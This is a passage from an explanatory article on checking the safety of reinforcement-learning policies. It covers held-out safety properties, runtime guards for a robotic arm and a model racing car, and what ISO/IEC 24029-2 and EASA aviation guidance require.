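### Keeping some properties for evaluation

One response is to treat properties like data, training on some and evaluating on others. A low violation rate on a property not used in training is evidence that the policy has learned something more general. This works only if the two sets differ enough. For example, "Never turn left if an obstacle is within 11 centimetres on the left" would be a poor test for a policy trained on the same rule with a 10-centimetre threshold.

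Holding back an important requirement from training can make the policy unsafe to use. A surgical robot, for example, must learn to avoid the spine. A team can avoid this problem by training trial policies on different subsets of the requirements, as Pore and colleagues did, and checking each policy on the properties it has not seen. The final policy can then train on all of them. The trial results give a rough idea of how well safety training generalizes to dangers that nobody specified, and in the surgical study they suggest that it generalizes poorly.

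A property held back for evaluation also stops being an independent test once a team changes the training because the policy failed it. Counting collisions in new surroundings, such as the unseen arena in the experiments by Marchesini and colleagues, provides a further check that does not depend on anyone's list of properties.

### Overriding the policy while it runs

If training leaves some violations, a guard can stop the agent from acting on them. Corsi and colleagues proposed this in 2021 for a robotic arm whose joints must not turn past their limits. ProVe first lists the boxes of inputs in which the policy violates a property. At each step, a simple controller then checks whether the current input is in one of these boxes, and can intervene if it is.

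The search has to be fast enough to keep up with the robot. The arm takes about 0.01 seconds to turn a joint by 2 degrees, and a complete search always took less than that for its trained policy, which had a low violation rate. With a violation rate of about 12 per cent, the search would have taken about 1.02 seconds, long enough for roughly a hundred such movements. The search time depends on the number of boxes rather than their total volume, so a policy with one large unsafe box would be easy to guard. Organising the list better would also speed up the search.

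For properties like these, though, a guard can work without the list by running the network and checking whether the property forbids the chosen action for the current input. This takes almost no time, whatever the violation rate. The stored regions are more useful before deployment, when engineers can see where the guard would step in and check that a safe alternative exists there. Either kind of guard relies on the sensor reading, so if the reading may be wrong, the guard must intervene in a wider region.

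A policy and its guard together have a violation rate of zero on the guarded properties, however bad the policy is. The policy's own violation rate, weighted by how often it receives each input, measures how often the guard has to intervene.

Some dangers only become visible several steps later, even though no single action breaks a rule. Clement and colleagues use their certificate for a model racing car to guard against such dangers. At each step, the guard predicts where the proposed steering would take the car. If the next state is still in the certified set, the car uses the proposed steering. Otherwise, a backup controller steers towards the middle of the free corridor.

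In five simulated runs with randomly placed obstacles, the car collided every time under the ordinary controller and never with the guard, which intervened in 58 per cent of steps on average. Clement and colleagues then used the same certificate on a physical car, which drove around six obstacles on a previously unseen track.

The backup controller alone collided in four of the five simulated runs, even though the proof is about this controller. The simulation must therefore have violated some of the proof's assumptions. One likely reason is that the verified model keeps the corridor's width constant, whereas obstacles narrow it. The guard also brakes when the predicted state lies outside the certified set, and some of its success may come from this braking, which the certificate does not cover.

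### What official guidance asks for

Marzari and colleagues write that the lack of rigorous guarantees is still a major barrier to deploying policies trained by reinforcement learning. Standards and regulators influence which guarantees a developer has to provide. The main international standard on formal methods for this purpose is ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), the second part of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*.

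According to the standard, statistics can demonstrate that a system keeps its performance under varying conditions, but "proving it requires some form of formal analysis". For stability, meaning that the output stays the same when the inputs change, a developer may ask whether the system is stable over a given domain or ask for the largest stable domain. The second answer can be a number, such as a robustness radius. In both cases, stability must hold throughout the domain, not just for a set of examples.

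ISO/IEC also allow developers to compare networks by their stability if the networks perform the same task and are checked for the same objective on the same domain. They recommend using stability for domains where the correct answer should be similar throughout. This would exclude a robot facing a pedestrian, where switching between left and right is harmless.

A proved radius therefore fits the standard well. A violation rate of 3 per cent cannot replace a proof, because it means the property is false somewhere in the region. A violation rate of zero found by sampling is only a demonstration. The clause on stability sets no threshold, so the developer still has to decide how large the radius must be.

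European aviation guidance is broader. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) summarised its approach for other authorities in September (EASA, 2026). It asks for evidence in proportion to the risk, including how the developer verified the model's "generalisation and robustness properties" and whether the tests cover normal, abnormal and extreme conditions. It also expects monitoring after deployment. The summary doesn't require a formal proof in every case or specify an acceptable violation rate.

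In a project with the aerospace company Collins, EASA found that formal methods can help to meet some of its certification objectives for stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The project combined formal methods with statistical techniques, and its example was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last.

The rules for policies are less developed. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover supervised learning, the training method used for the ACAS Xu networks, but EASA left reinforcement learning for a later extension, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026, EASA included reinforcement learning in a proposed third issue of its technical guidance and opened it for comment for ten weeks.
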